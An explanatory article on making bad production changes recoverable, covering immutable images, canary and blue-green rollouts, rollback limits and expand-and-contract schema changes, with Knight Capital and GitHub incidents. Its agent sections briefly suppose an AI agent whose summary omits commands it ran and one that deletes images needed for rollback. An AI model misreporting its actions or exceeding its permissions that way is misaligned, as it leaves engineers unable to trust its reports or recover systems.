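# Immutable infrastructure, progressive delivery and feature flags: making bad production changes recoverable

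## What makes a production failure recoverable

Immutable infrastructure, progressive delivery and feature flags are practices for changing software while people are using it. All three are based on the assumption that some changes will be bad, however carefully engineers test them. They are meant to limit how many users a bad change reaches and to let the team running the software undo it quickly.

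Production is the set of live systems that users depend on. Deploying a new version means installing it on production machines, and releasing it means letting users reach its new behaviour. Many teams do both at once, but they can be done separately. On Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, a successful production deployment normally takes over the site's public address immediately. Customers can turn that off. Vercel's *Environments* explains that the new build then runs with production settings at its own address until someone promotes it, and that promotion moves the public address to it without rebuilding anything. Until then the version is deployed but not released, though a tester who tries it may still be working with real customer data.

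As a noun, a release is a version made ready to deploy. It is usually an artifact, the packaged output of a build, which every machine installs unchanged. A common artifact is a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs to run.

### Why changes cause so many failures

Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to binary pushes, which install a new version of a program, and configuration pushes, which change the settings or data that running programs read. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems (the reviews that engineers write after an outage) from 2010 to 2017. Binary pushes triggered 37% of the outages and configuration pushes 31%. Changes in user behaviour ranked third at 9%, and hardware accounted for 2%. The eight listed triggers add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that Google left rarer ones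 out of the count.

*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (Dauginis and Chen) reports that well over 75% of outages at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders in real time, followed bad deployments in the company's early days. At the time, the company handled all its orders in one region, and a new version quickly took over all customer traffic. When a version failed, engineers had to work out by hand which deployment was at fault and put the old version back, which could take more than an hour.

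Subbu's *Incidents* found that changes triggered only about a third of the impact of incidents at one large enterprise, and that software deployments made up about half of that third. Subbu measured impact while Google counted outages, so the figures are not directly comparable, but change was still the most common trigger in his data. Changes seem to be the largest single source of trouble in all three places, though they may not cause most outages everywhere.

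Testing catches many faults, but some defects appear only under real traffic, because a test environment is never quite the same as production and no set of tests covers everything users will do. Companies also cannot stop making changes, since bug fixes and security patches are changes too.

### How much harm a bad change does

A simple model gives the size of the damage:

*harm = traffic × share exposed × failure rate among those exposed × time until reversal*

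A hypothetical online checkout handles 1,000 customer requests a second, such as instructions to pay, and normally 0.1% of them fail, or one a second. The team then deploys a version with a bug that makes a further 20% fail, or 200 a second if every customer is using it. If the team takes an hour to find the cause and reverse the change, 720,000 extra requests fail, which is more than would normally fail in eight days.

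| How the bad version goes out | Share exposed | Time until reversal | Extra failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, slow reversal | 100% | 60 minutes | 720,000 |
| To everyone, fast reversal | 100% | 5 minutes | 60,000 |
| To a few first, slow reversal | 5% | 60 minutes | 36,000 |
| To a few first, fast reversal | 5% | 5 minutes | 3,000 |

Because the factors multiply, reducing both the share and the time limits harm far more than reducing either alone. The same bug causes 1/240 as much harm in the last row as in the first.

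Google does a version of this calculation with time held fixed. If a defect fails 20% of requests and is released to 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. Google acknowledges that this model has clear flaws, including its assumption of uniform load, but recommends starting with it because elaborate models tend to take more effort than they are worth. Dauginis and Chen also account for time in their example, where a bad version that reaches 5% of traffic for three minutes, at 1,000 orders a minute, can affect up to 150 customers.

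Once a change is being released, a team can mainly influence two of the four factors, the share exposed and the time. It has little control over traffic, which depends on customers, or the failure rate, which depends on the bug. A team could deploy at three in the morning, when traffic is lower, but performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so they may stay hidden until traffic rises.

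The blast radius of a change is the share of users, machines or data that it can harm before someone stops it. In a staged rollout, the team reduces this share by releasing the change to a small part of production first and widening the release in steps, usually with a waiting period, called the bake time, at each one.

Recovery time is the time a person or an automated system takes to detect the fault, decide what to do about it and reverse the change. Different practices shorten each of these steps.

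Failures are hard to detect in a staged rollout because most requests still go to the old version, which dilutes the new version's errors in the overall error rate. Suppose the checkout's bug is milder and makes only a further 1% of requests fail. With 5% of traffic on the new version, the error rate for the whole service rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, which may go unnoticed. Canary analysis instead compares the canary, the small part of production that gets the change first, with the control group, the part still on the old version. Their error rates are 1.1% and 0.1%, a difference that is much easier to see.

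Deciding to reverse a change can take longer than detecting the failure. Someone has to conclude that the latest change is to blame and that reversing it is safe, often without knowing the cause. *Availability and Beyond*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, advises operators to take the fastest path back to normal and to prioritize relieving the impact over solving the problem. This works because the trigger of an outage is different from its root cause, so undoing a push can end an outage long before anybody understands the underlying problem, which may be a design mistake made years before. A team can also automate part of the decision by having software stop the rollout when the canary does much worse than the control group.

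How long a reversal takes depends on what the team prepared beforehand. A rollback returns production to an earlier version. A team that can't roll back has to fix forward, which Google describes as finding the defect, patching it and deploying the patch while users continue to get errors. Immutable infrastructure makes rollback faster and more certain because engineers replace servers and containers instead of altering them after they start, so the old version is still available exactly as it ran. A feature flag can be faster still. It is a condition in the code whose value engineers can change while the program runs to turn some behaviour on or off, so they can disable a faulty function without deploying anything. A flag kept for that purpose is called a kill switch.

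Detection takes longer when a bad change reaches a smaller share of traffic. Suppose the checkout's monitoring raises an alarm after 100 extra failures. That takes half a second if the original bug reaches everyone and ten seconds if it reaches 5% of traffic, so 100 requests fail before the alarm in both cases. The small canary limits the damage after the alarm, while people are deciding and the reversal is running, because 600 requests fail each minute instead of 12,000. A small first stage therefore helps most when a team is slow to decide or slow to reverse.

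### Where the terms come from

These practices developed separately, and their names appeared over several years. In *Phoenix Server*, Martin Fowler (2012) proposed regularly destroying servers and rebuilding them from scratch to counter configuration drift, the build-up of small unrecorded changes on a long-lived machine. He took the term "phoenix server" from his colleague Kornelis Sietsma. In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, Chad Fowler (2013) argued for "immutable infrastructure", in which nobody changes a server between rebuilds either. To upgrade, the team builds a new server and throws the old one away. His company had been moving that way for only four months, and he called the idea a work in progress. Canary releases are named after the birds that miners carried underground, which succumbed to dangerous gases before people did. Feature flags came from the habit of adding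 unfinished code to a shared codebase and keeping it switched off until it was ready. "Progressive delivery" means exposing a change to growing groups of users, with a check before each step. James Governor (2018) introduced the term in *Towards Progressive Delivery*, though his colleague Stephens (2025), in *Progressive Delivery*, credits him with helping to coin it.

### Damage that outlasts the reversal

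The formula has no term for damage that remains after the change is rolled back. Suppose the checkout's new version charges some customers twice. The servers record those requests as successes, so the error rate does not change. When someone notices, a rollback prevents further double charges but does not refund the earlier ones. In five minutes at 5% exposure, 15,000 requests pass through the new version, and the team has to search them for customers to repay.

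A failure is fully recoverable only if the harm stops when customers are no longer exposed to the bad change. A page that fails to load comes close, since most customers will try again. But a rollback does not restore deleted records, refund payments or recall emails. Releasing a change in stages still helps, because fewer customers get a wrong charge in the first place, and a fast rollback limits how many more do. Rolling back can also cause a second failure if the new version has stored data in a form that the old one cannot read.

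In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that canary releases, feature flags and blue-green deployment (running two copies of production and switching traffic between them) were made for stateless web services, which keep nothing from one request to the next. They study robots, which do carry state forward. In simulated tests with a robot arm, they let new versions of its skills go live and then drift into bad behaviour, and rollback succeeded in 79.8% of those cases. Results from one simulated robot are weak evidence of the rate in other systems, but they show that having the old version available does not guarantee getting the old behaviour back.

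### When an AI agent makes the change

Until recently, a person made or approved almost every change to production. Increasingly, changes come from autonomous agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with tools, without a person approving each one. An agent can write code and send it through the usual release process. It can also act directly on live systems, such as by changing a setting or deleting a database, and then there may be no canary and no earlier version to restore.

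On 17 June 2026, Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments to its infrastructure, up from under 3% six months earlier. Its chief executive later put the share at 60% in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews.AI's *Guillermo Rauch*.

The agents' share of the production changes that users see could be a good deal lower than half, because these percentages also count previews. Vercel defines a deployment as the result of any successful build, including previews, which are test copies it creates by default whenever someone pushes code outside the main production branch. An agent that makes five attempts at a fix on a side branch produces five previews and perhaps one production deployment. The June announcement does not separate the two kinds.

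The trend is still clear, and other counts show it too. Agents now start more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a codebase) on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*. The number of merged pull requests rose from 538 million in 2025 to 1.3 billion in 2026. The harm formula covers one bad change, and the total harm to a service is the sum across all its bad changes. As Google points out in a paper on the arithmetic of availability, a service's reliability is limited by how often incidents happen and how long they take to detect and repair. If a team ships 2.4 times as many changes, which is GitHub's growth over the year, and the same fraction of them are bad, it has to cut the harm from each bad change by more than half to keep the total from rising.

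At Vercel's London conference in 2026, André Balleyguier of the AI company Anthropic discussed what an agent should be free to do alone. According to Vercel's summary, he would judge each action by its reversibility and blast radius, and contain it accordingly. Engineers have long had reason to judge changes made by people the same way. Doing so is more urgent with an agent because it can take its next action before anyone has looked at the last.

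## Building releases that can be put back unchanged

A team can roll back only if the earlier version still exists. When engineers edit servers in place, it often doesn't, even if the old code is stored.

### How servers drift apart

Suppose the checkout runs on 20 servers that were identical two years ago. Since then, an engineer has lengthened a timeout on one of them during an outage, two have missed a security patch because they were offline, and somebody has set up a nightly job on another to stop its disk from filling. These differences are called configuration drift. Chad Fowler says drift usually starts when an engineer edits a file to end an outage and leaves copying the edit into the team's configuration tool for later. After enough of these edits, the team is afraid to change or replace the server because nobody knows everything about how it works.

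Drift makes faults hard to reproduce, since a bug may appear on one server and not on its neighbour. It also means the team can no longer put back the previous version as it was. "Version 41" names only the checkout's own code, but what worked last month was that code together with particular libraries, patches and settings on each server, and nobody recorded the combination. If version 42 fails, the team can copy the version 41 code back, but it will run with whatever else the version 42 installation changed, perhaps a newer encryption library, in a combination that may never have run before. Amazon Web Services' *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists this kind of in-place deployment among the practices to avoid. A team that altered its systems to install the new version has to alter them again to restore the old one, which lengthens the outage.

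Configuration tools such as Chef and Puppet counter drift by re-applying a defined configuration to every server at intervals. Martin Fowler pointed out that they correct only what a team has told them to manage. Chef would reset the checkout's timeout if the team had listed the file that sets it, but it would leave the nightly job alone. The messaging company Slack ran tens of thousands of rented servers this way. Slack's *Shipyard* says that drift was inevitable under that model, even after the company's engineers had made rollouts safer. They built a new platform that replaces servers instead of updating them.

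### From source code to running servers

In the immutable procedure, the team first puts everything that determines version 42 under version control. A build system then turns one recorded state of that source into a container image. According to HashiCorp, which makes infrastructure management tools, such an image contains the base layer of an operating system, the libraries the program needs, the program and its startup configuration.

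The team builds the image once and uses it everywhere. Separate builds for testing and production would be risky because they can differ even when the source is the same, for example if somebody published a new version of a library between them. *What Is Immutable Infrastructure?*, from Pulumi, another maker of infrastructure tools, says that a team can rebuild any environment from source at any time. That is true only if the build names the exact version of every library and all those versions are still available, so it is safer to keep the image as well as the source.

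The image needs a name that always refers to the same contents. Container systems use a digest, which is a hash of the image's contents. A hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length, and changing a single byte of the data gives a completely different value. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), which maintains the standard format for container images, requires the hash to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can in practice find two different contents with the same digest. A server that downloads the image can recalculate the digest and compare it with the one it expected. If they match and the expected digest came from a trusted source, the image is unmodified, even if the image itself came from an untrusted source. A match proves only that the two copies are the same, so both may contain the same bug.

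The team therefore tests the image itself. At Slack, the build service starts temporary servers from each new base image and runs tests on them before publishing the image. If version 42 passes its tests, the team approves its digest, and production runs the same bytes that passed.

Next, the team starts new servers from the image while the old ones keep serving customers. The new servers fetch the few values available only at startup, such as passwords and their region. Slack moved slow work, such as installing packages, into the build, so its servers are ready in seconds instead of minutes. This speeds up rollbacks as much as deployments.

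The team checks the new servers before any customer reaches them. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes how to do this on ECS, Amazon's service for running containers. ECS can send test requests to the new version at a separate address while customers continue to use the old one. It can also call a program that the team has written, wait for the result, and roll back if the program reports a failure. If the new version fails these checks, no customers are affected and the team deletes the new servers. If it passes, the team moves customer traffic to it, either gradually or all at once.

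Nobody has altered the servers running version 41 during this process. If they are still running, the team rolls back by pointing traffic at them again. If they have been shut down, the team starts new ones from the version 41 image, whose digest is in the deployment records, and points traffic at those. HashiCorp's *Create immutable infrastructure* contrasts this with fixing the current servers. With a rollback, nobody has to work out during an outage what the new version changed or how to undo it.

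### Keeping the old version within reach

Reversal takes longer when less of the old version is still running. In a rolling update, the deployment system replaces servers a few at a time. ECS lets the team set the minimum and maximum number that may run during the update. If the checkout needs 20 working servers and may run up to 25, ECS starts five new ones, waits until they are healthy, stops five old ones, and repeats until it has replaced all 20. If fewer than 20 servers can handle the load for a while, the team could let the total drop during the update and do without the five spares.

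Once the update is complete, a rollback has to repeat the same cycle with the old image. Suppose each round takes two minutes. The share of traffic on the bad version is 100% in the first round, then 75%, 50% and 25%. The bug from the first worked example makes a further 20% of requests fail, so 60,000 more requests fail after the team decides to roll back.

Blue-green deployment avoids most of that delay. Martin Fowler's *Blue Green Deployment* (2010) describes two production environments, as identical as possible, with a router in front. Blue serves customers while the team prepares the new version on green. The router then sends all traffic to green, and back to blue if something goes wrong. According to arc42's *Blue-green deployment*, an entry in a reference guide to software quality, switching back takes seconds. If it takes ten seconds, the checkout loses 2,000 more requests instead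 of 60,000.

Blue/green deployment requires a second set of servers. AWS's *Amazon ECS blue/green deployments* warns that resource use may double during a deployment, including the bake time, when the old version stays on standby. With a one-hour bake time, the checkout uses 20 extra server-hours per deployment, compared with less than one for the rolling update. AWS thinks this is worth it for most teams, though it also makes money from renting out the servers. It is probably worth it for the checkout, since the extra servers cost little compared with 58,000 failed payments.

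ECS deletes the blue servers when the bake time ends, so a fault that takes a day to appear needs the slower kind of rollback. In Fowler's original version, both environments are permanent and swap roles, and the team loses fast rollback when it starts testing its next release in the idle one. Two permanent environments can also drift apart, like any other servers, unless the team rebuilds them each time. Blue-green deployment and immutable infrastructure work well together, but a team can use either without the other.

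After switching the router back, the team still has to deal with orders that customers placed while green was live. Fowler suggests feeding transactions to both environments or starting the new version in read-only mode. If the two environments share a database, the old version must be able to read what the new one has written.

A phone can store a second copy of its operating system to fall back on if an update fails. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes one such scheme, which the project now labels "legacy". The phone has two sets of system partitions, called slots. It runs from one slot while an update program writes the new system to the other, reads it back and checks it against the expected hash. At the next restart, the phone tries the new slot. If the new system fails to start after several attempts, the phone automatically returns to the old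 slot.

The automatic fallback covers a narrow range of faults. Android treats a system as successful if it can start, run and install another update, even if the user interface keeps crashing, because a further update can fix the rest. Android runs its integrity check before starting services that might make irreversible changes, because the old system might not work properly afterwards. The next update overwrites the old slot, so a phone can't go back more than one version.

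| Method | What remains of the old version | Time to reverse | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling update | Only its image, once the update is complete | Minutes, while new servers start | Little or none |
| Blue-green | A full running environment, until the bake time ends | Seconds | Up to double, during the deployment |
| Two system partitions | A complete system in the unused slot, until the next update | One restart, or several if the phone retries first | Storage for a second system |

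### What belongs in the artifact

A team can reliably return to an artifact only if it includes everything the program's behaviour depends on, settings as well as libraries. Suppose version 41 of the checkout reads its payment timeout in milliseconds and version 42 reads it in seconds, so the team changes the setting from 30,000 to 30. If the setting is stored separately and the team rolls back only the code, version 41 gives each payment 30 milliseconds to finish, and almost all of them fail. Slack prevents this by pairing each machine image with the configuration scripts from one recorded state of the source and deploying the two as a single unit.

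Teams should also version their infrastructure definitions, the text files that describe the servers, networks and load balancers that a tool such as HashiCorp's Terraform creates. If version 42 came with a new routing rule, a team rolling it back may also need to restore the old rule. Teams need to be careful when restoring an old definition, because the tool may delete whatever the newer one added, including storage that now holds customers' data.

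Secrets such as passwords and encryption keys must stay out of images. HashiCorp warns that anyone who can read an image can extract its secrets, and that changing a password would mean rebuilding every image that contains it. Servers should instead fetch secrets when they start. This also helps with rollback, because a server started from last month's image can still log in to the database if the password has changed since.

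The database itself also stays outside, along with uploaded files and anything else that must survive when the team throws a server away. Pulumi calls this separation the biggest adjustment for teams adopting the model.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a deployment missed one server, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

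Knight was changing its order router to prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere and never retested the function. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, which is itself risky.

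Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers over several days. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The gradual rollout revealed nothing because no orders in the exchange's programme could reach the new code until the programme began on 1 August.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost roughly $10 million a minute. SEC (2013) also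 announced a $12 million penalty, which Knight agreed to pay without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers went back to the old code while the flagged orders kept coming, so Power Peg started on them too.

Immutable infrastructure would very likely have prevented the first mistake. If Knight had started all eight servers from one image, no technician could have forgotten to copy a file to one of them, and a tool comparing digests would have caught any server still running the old version. The SEC found that even a written rule requiring a second check could have prevented the incident.

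Easy rollback would not have prevented the second mistake. Knight's previous image would have contained Power Peg, so a perfect rollback to it would have had the same effect as removing the new code. The old code had been harmless for years only because no orders arrived with the flag set, and it became dangerous once they did. Restoring an artifact restores its old behaviour only if its inputs are also the same as before. To stop the losses, Knight had to disconnect the router or stop the flagged orders, and the SEC faulted the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

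### How a stored version becomes unusable

A team that has adopted all of this can still find during an outage that its old version is missing or doesn't work. One common cause is the tag, a readable label such as "v41" that people use in place of the long digest. A tag can move to a different image but a digest can't, according to *Images*, part of the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs containers across many machines. For most tags, Kubernetes by default downloads an image only if the machine has no copy under that name. If someone rebuilds the checkout and reuses the tag "v41", machines with the old image keep running it while the others fetch the new one, so servers may run different code under the same name. The tag "latest" is worse because Kubernetes by default looks it up again whenever a container starts, so a container that crashes and restarts can come back as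 a newer version. Teams can avoid both problems by deploying by digest.

Old images take up storage, so they also get deleted. Pulumi recommends a policy for pruning them, and Slack's build service cleans up its old base images automatically. Kubernetes keeps records of ten earlier revisions by default, and Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* gives a single command for returning to one of them. But each record holds only the name of an image, which is kept in a separate store with its own deletion rules. If the image is gone, the new containers wait while Kubernetes retries the download, at intervals that grow to five minutes. Servers that are already running don't need to download anything, so the loss may go unnoticed until someone attempts a rollback. A sensible pruning policy keeps every image in use and every image the team might still want to go back to.

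An intact image can also stop working. If the checkout's image from March includes a 90-day certificate, its digest still matches in July, but other services will refuse its connections. Slack therefore treats certificates like passwords and refreshes them on running servers, a setup its engineers call "semi-immutable". The drawback is that rolling back the image won't undo a faulty certificate. An old image also brings back security holes that later versions closed, so a rollback to a version several months old should be brief.

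In an emergency, somebody may still edit a live server. AWS suggests making this impossible by switching off remote logins (*REL08-BP04 Deploy using immutable infrastructure*). Slack lets engineers apply an urgent fix to running servers but expects them to replace those servers afterwards. Logging in to a production server by hand also marks it for replacement. A pause button stops all automatic replacement during an incident. Slack's approach seems more realistic for a large company, but the team still has to put the fix into the source, or the replacement servers will start without it and the fault will return.

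Engineers are tempted to edit servers by hand because the proper route is slow. Correcting one mistyped character means building an image, testing it and replacing every server. If that takes 15 minutes for the checkout and a manual edit takes one, the original bug would cause 168,000 more failed requests in the extra 14 minutes. Usually the team can avoid this delay by going back to the previous image, which doesn't require building anything. They can't when no earlier version would work either, for instance because a bank has changed the format of its payment messages.

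Some systems don't suit immutable infrastructure. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* states that the model needs full automation, which is possible only where software can control every part of the environment. Slack reports that its platform works well for short-lived services but that the company is still working out how to handle servers that store data, which it can't replace quickly.

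### When an agent deploys

An autonomous agent that can log in to servers can cause drift far faster than an engineer can. If it runs 40 commands on one machine while looking for a fault, the team has to retrace all 40 to know the machine's state, and the agent's summary may leave some out. If the agent can change production only by submitting a new image, the team doesn't depend on that summary. ECS records which version each deployment replaced and which one it installed, and version control and build logs show what changed, when, and who approved it. If those records include image digests, the team can fetch the exact image that was running at, say, 3:15 and examine it.

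The team can also deny the agent any login to production servers, or apply Slack's rule to it and soon replace every server it touches. Either way, none of its manual edits last. But replacing a server doesn't reverse what the agent did elsewhere, and an agent with permission to delete images or whole environments can destroy what the team needs to roll back.

Chad Fowler, in *Immutable Infrastructure, Immutable Code*, extends the idea to AI-written code. He argues that editing this code in place is a kind of drift, which AI speeds up, and that teams should regenerate a component from its specification instead of modifying it. Two servers started from the same image are identical, but a model that writes a component twice from the same specification will probably produce two different programs, which will behave alike only in what the specification and tests cover. Fowler would answer that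 any behaviour worth keeping belongs in the specification, but few teams have specifications that complete. A team that follows his advice therefore has more reason to keep its old images, since regenerating a component may not bring back the version that worked.

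## Keeping data compatible with the previous version

Blue-green deployment can put the checkout's old version back in ten seconds, but the data stays as the new version left it. Suppose version 42 compresses each customer's saved basket before writing it to disk. If the team rolls back an hour later, version 41 can't read those baskets because it has no code to decompress them. In AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Sandeep Pokkunuri gives compression as an example and reports that the most common reason Amazon couldn't roll back was a change to the protocol, the conventions programs follow when they write data for one another.

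A team can run into the same problem without rolling back, because during a staged rollout both versions run at once, share a database and send each other messages. GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and deploying code, tells its engineers to assume that a lot of time passes between the steps of an update. Each version therefore has to read what the other writes. Engineers usually remember that new code must read old data, but the reverse is easier to forget because old code has to read new data only during a rollout or after a rollback.

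Changing a single number can make two versions incompatible. In another of Pokkunuri's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds, and each closes the connection if the signal is late. A new version sends it every ten seconds. Either version works by itself, but during the rollout the old servers keep closing their connections to the new ones.

Caches, which store recent results for reuse, can also cause problems after a rollback. If version 42 caches prices in a new layout, version 41 may misread them. The team can avoid this by putting a format number in the name of every cache entry, so that each version finds only entries it can read. However, version 41 may then return to an almost empty cache, which increases the load on the database.

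### How upgrades fail

In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 user-reported upgrade failures in eight open-source systems, including the Cassandra database and the Hadoop file system (HDFS). They searched the projects' bug trackers for the word "upgrade", drew cases at random and had at least two people investigate each one. They left out bugs that would also appear on a fresh installation of the new version.

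In 63% of the failures, the two versions handled data in incompatible ways. Stored data accounted for 60% of these incompatibilities and network messages for 40%. In one case, the old version of the cluster manager Mesos saved its state without an ID and the new version required one, so the upgrade crashed every worker machine. Most of the other failures happened when the upgrade procedure interfered with normal work.

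These failures were unusually severe. About 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of similar systems. Of the 112 bugs that the researchers could date, 70 were found only after release. Yet none needed more than three machines to reproduce, and nearly 90% needed no special timing. Developers had missed them largely because their standard tests ran one version at a time.

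The problem persists. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) generated upgrade tests automatically and found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the HBase database. Six crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data. The paper also describes an older Cassandra bug that raised no error. If someone had earlier dropped a column from a table, a request for one row could return two after an upgrade.

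The 2021 study is better evidence of why versions clash than of how often rollback fails. It covers upgrades, and Zhang and colleagues point out that users who got around a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported it. The eight systems are infrastructure for storing and processing data, so the proportions could be quite different for a web service like the checkout.

### Renaming a column

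The team wants to rename the `amount` column in the checkout database's orders table to `total_charged`. Suppose they rename it in one step and then start a rolling update. Every server still on the old version fails when it looks for `amount`. If every request reads that column, 300,000 requests fail during the four two-minute rounds described earlier. Rolling back to the old version would make all requests fail.

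The safe method, called expand and contract, is to add the new form beside the old one, move everything across, and only then remove the old one. According to Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, Joshua Kerievsky originated the idea and explained it in a 2010 talk. The steps here follow the order that Taylor Barnett of the database company PlanetScale recommends in *Backward compatible database changes*. Version 50 is running at the start.

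| Step | Version running afterwards | Earlier versions that can still run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add `total_charged`, empty | 50: reads and writes `amount` | Any that could run before |
| 2. Write both columns | 51: reads `amount`, writes both | 50 |
| 3. Copy the old rows across | 51 | 50, if the team repeats the copying afterwards |
| 4. Read the new column | 52: reads `total_charged`, writes both | 51, and then 50 |
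| 5. Stop writing the old column | 53: reads and writes `total_charged` | 52 only |
| 6. Drop `amount` | 53 | None |

In step 1, the new column has to accept empty values or have a default, because version 50 will keep adding orders without filling it in. In step 2, the team should wait until every server runs version 51 before copying anything. Otherwise the remaining version 50 servers will keep adding orders that the copy misses.

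The copying in step 3 can take from seconds to more than a day, so on a large table the team does it in small batches in the background. If they have to return to version 50 during this time, customers won't notice, but any order that version 50 changes will have a new amount in one column and an outdated one in the other. When the team tries again, they need to copy every row where the columns differ, not just the rows where `total_charged` is empty.

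From step 4 on, nothing reads `amount`, and version 52 keeps writing it only so that version 51 will have complete data after a rollback. To roll back to version 50, the team has to return every server to version 51 first, because if versions 50 and 52 ran together, the orders that version 50 created would have no total for version 52 to read.

The team can no longer roll back to version 51 after the first order in step 5, because that order has no `amount` for version 51 to read. They could make rollback possible again by copying values from the new column to the old one. They also need to allow `amount` to be empty before deploying version 53, or the database may reject every new order.

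After step 6, even version 52 fails, because it writes to a column that no longer exists. Database tools let a team write a reverse step for each change, but the team can't rely on one here. In an example from GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, the reverse step for a dropped column adds the column back without its data. Barnett describes the pattern as allowing rollback without data loss at any step, but this is true only before step 6.

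Advice differs on how fast to go. In *Expand/Contract*, Hodgson (2023) wants teams to move quickly because he has seen several struggle to finish the clean-up once they had the benefit they wanted. He says a practised team that deploys on demand can complete the sequence in an hour or two, while one that deploys every two weeks may need a month or two. But a team that finishes in two hours has given up its old versions before a slow fault can appear. It makes more sense to hurry through the first four steps and wait before the last two. Barnett waits a few days before deleting. She also suggests first renaming the unused column or table, so that any forgotten program that still reads it gets an error while the data survives.

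Hodgson adds that a team whose service can tolerate downtime should consider making the change all at once. Some internal tools can go offline for ten minutes at night, but the checkout would reject 600,000 requests in that time at its usual rate.

### When nobody reads the column but the code still does

Dropping a database column can cause an outage even if no application code uses it. Many programs access their database through an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that turns rows into objects. An ORM may load the list of columns when the program starts and include all of them in its queries, even those the program's own code never uses.

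GitHub had two outages of this kind in August 2025 (GitHub, 2025). On 5 August it dropped a column that its code no longer used directly, but the ORM still referred to the column, and errors peaked at about 4% of all web and API traffic. Engineers deployed a change telling the ORM to ignore the column, but the fix missed some smaller environments, which led to a follow-up incident. On 27 August they dropped a column behind Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, and an average of 36% of Copilot requests failed. GitHub then blocked all column drops until it had better safeguards. A year later, queries failed again after a migration (a scripted change to a database) removed an index that a configuration setting still referred to (GitHub, *Incident with Pull Requests and Issues*, 2026).

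For this reason, GitLab drops a column over three releases. The first makes the ORM ignore the column, the second drops it, and the third removes the ignore rule. In the checkout's sequence, version 53 should include the ignore rule. A feature flag does not protect against this problem if turning it back on runs code that reads the dropped column.

A destructive migration can also prevent the rollback of unrelated changes. GitLab used to run such migrations at the end of each deployment, and a package that included one could not be rolled back, whatever had caused the incident. GitLab's *The post-deploy migrations execution is changing* (2022) announced that these migrations would run separately, about once a day. Before a rollback, staff run a command that checks whether the previous package is newer than the latest migration run (*Rollback a deployment*). GitLab keeps rollback possible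 for longer after a riskier change. Its *Rails 7.2 Manual Rollout to production* (2025), the plan for upgrading the framework its site is built on, prohibited these migrations for the rest of the day and named the package to return to.

### Changing a message format in two deployments

Suppose some checkout servers put a message on a queue for every paid order, and others later read these messages to arrange delivery. The messages are in XML, and the team wants to switch to JSON. If one deployment changes how servers both write and read messages, upgraded servers will send JSON to servers that can't read it yet.

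AWS splits such a change into two phases, Prepare and Activate. In Prepare, the team deploys version 61, which reads both formats but still writes XML. They can still return to version 60 because no JSON exists yet. In Activate, they deploy version 62, which writes JSON. If it fails, they return to version 61, which can read everything in the queue. They can't go straight back to version 60, so AWS usually waits a few days between the phases to be confident that version 60 won't be needed.

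The method works only if Prepare has reached every server, but many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers is healthy. If only 19 of the checkout's 20 servers have version 61, the last one will fail on every JSON message it picks up after Activate. When Pokkunuri coordinated a protocol change across a huge number of servers for Amazon's DynamoDB database, he checked that each phase had succeeded on every server.

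The team can remove the code for reading XML once the queue has no XML messages left. For files in permanent storage, they first have to rewrite every old file. When readers and writers are separate services, the team upgrades the readers before the writers and rolls them back in the opposite order.

A new optional field may not need two phases, but old servers must ignore fields they don't recognise and keep them when they save the record again. An old server that discards unknown fields will silently erase the new version's data each time it updates an order.

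Some database and messaging products have a built-in Activate step, which may run almost immediately by default. Redpanda, which streams messages between programs, commits to a new release within seconds of the last server restarting, and older versions then cannot start. Redpanda's *Defer Upgrade Finalization* explains how customers with a paid licence can postpone that commitment from version 26.2 onwards. Until they finalize the upgrade, features that need new formats stay off and the old release can read everything on disk. Cockroach Labs warns users of its database that after finalizing an upgrade, their only option in a catastrophic failure is to start a new cluster on the old version and restore a backup. A team that leaves the default on may lose the ability to roll back before it has seen how the new version handles heavy load.

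AWS tests whether a change is reversible by upgrading and downgrading the software in a test environment with several servers and continuous traffic. Engineers deploy to half the servers, then to the rest, and then roll back in the same stages, leaving enough time at each stage for every background job to run. The DynamoDB team also tests after the rollback because the rolled-back state might differ from the state the software started in (quoted in Willison, 2022).

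### Sorting changes by how they can be undone

Rollback is only one of several remedies, and which one a team needs depends on the damage.

| What undoes it | Example at the checkout | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback alone | A payment page that fails to load | The requests that failed |
| Restoring data | Deleted order records | Gaps where later writes are lost |
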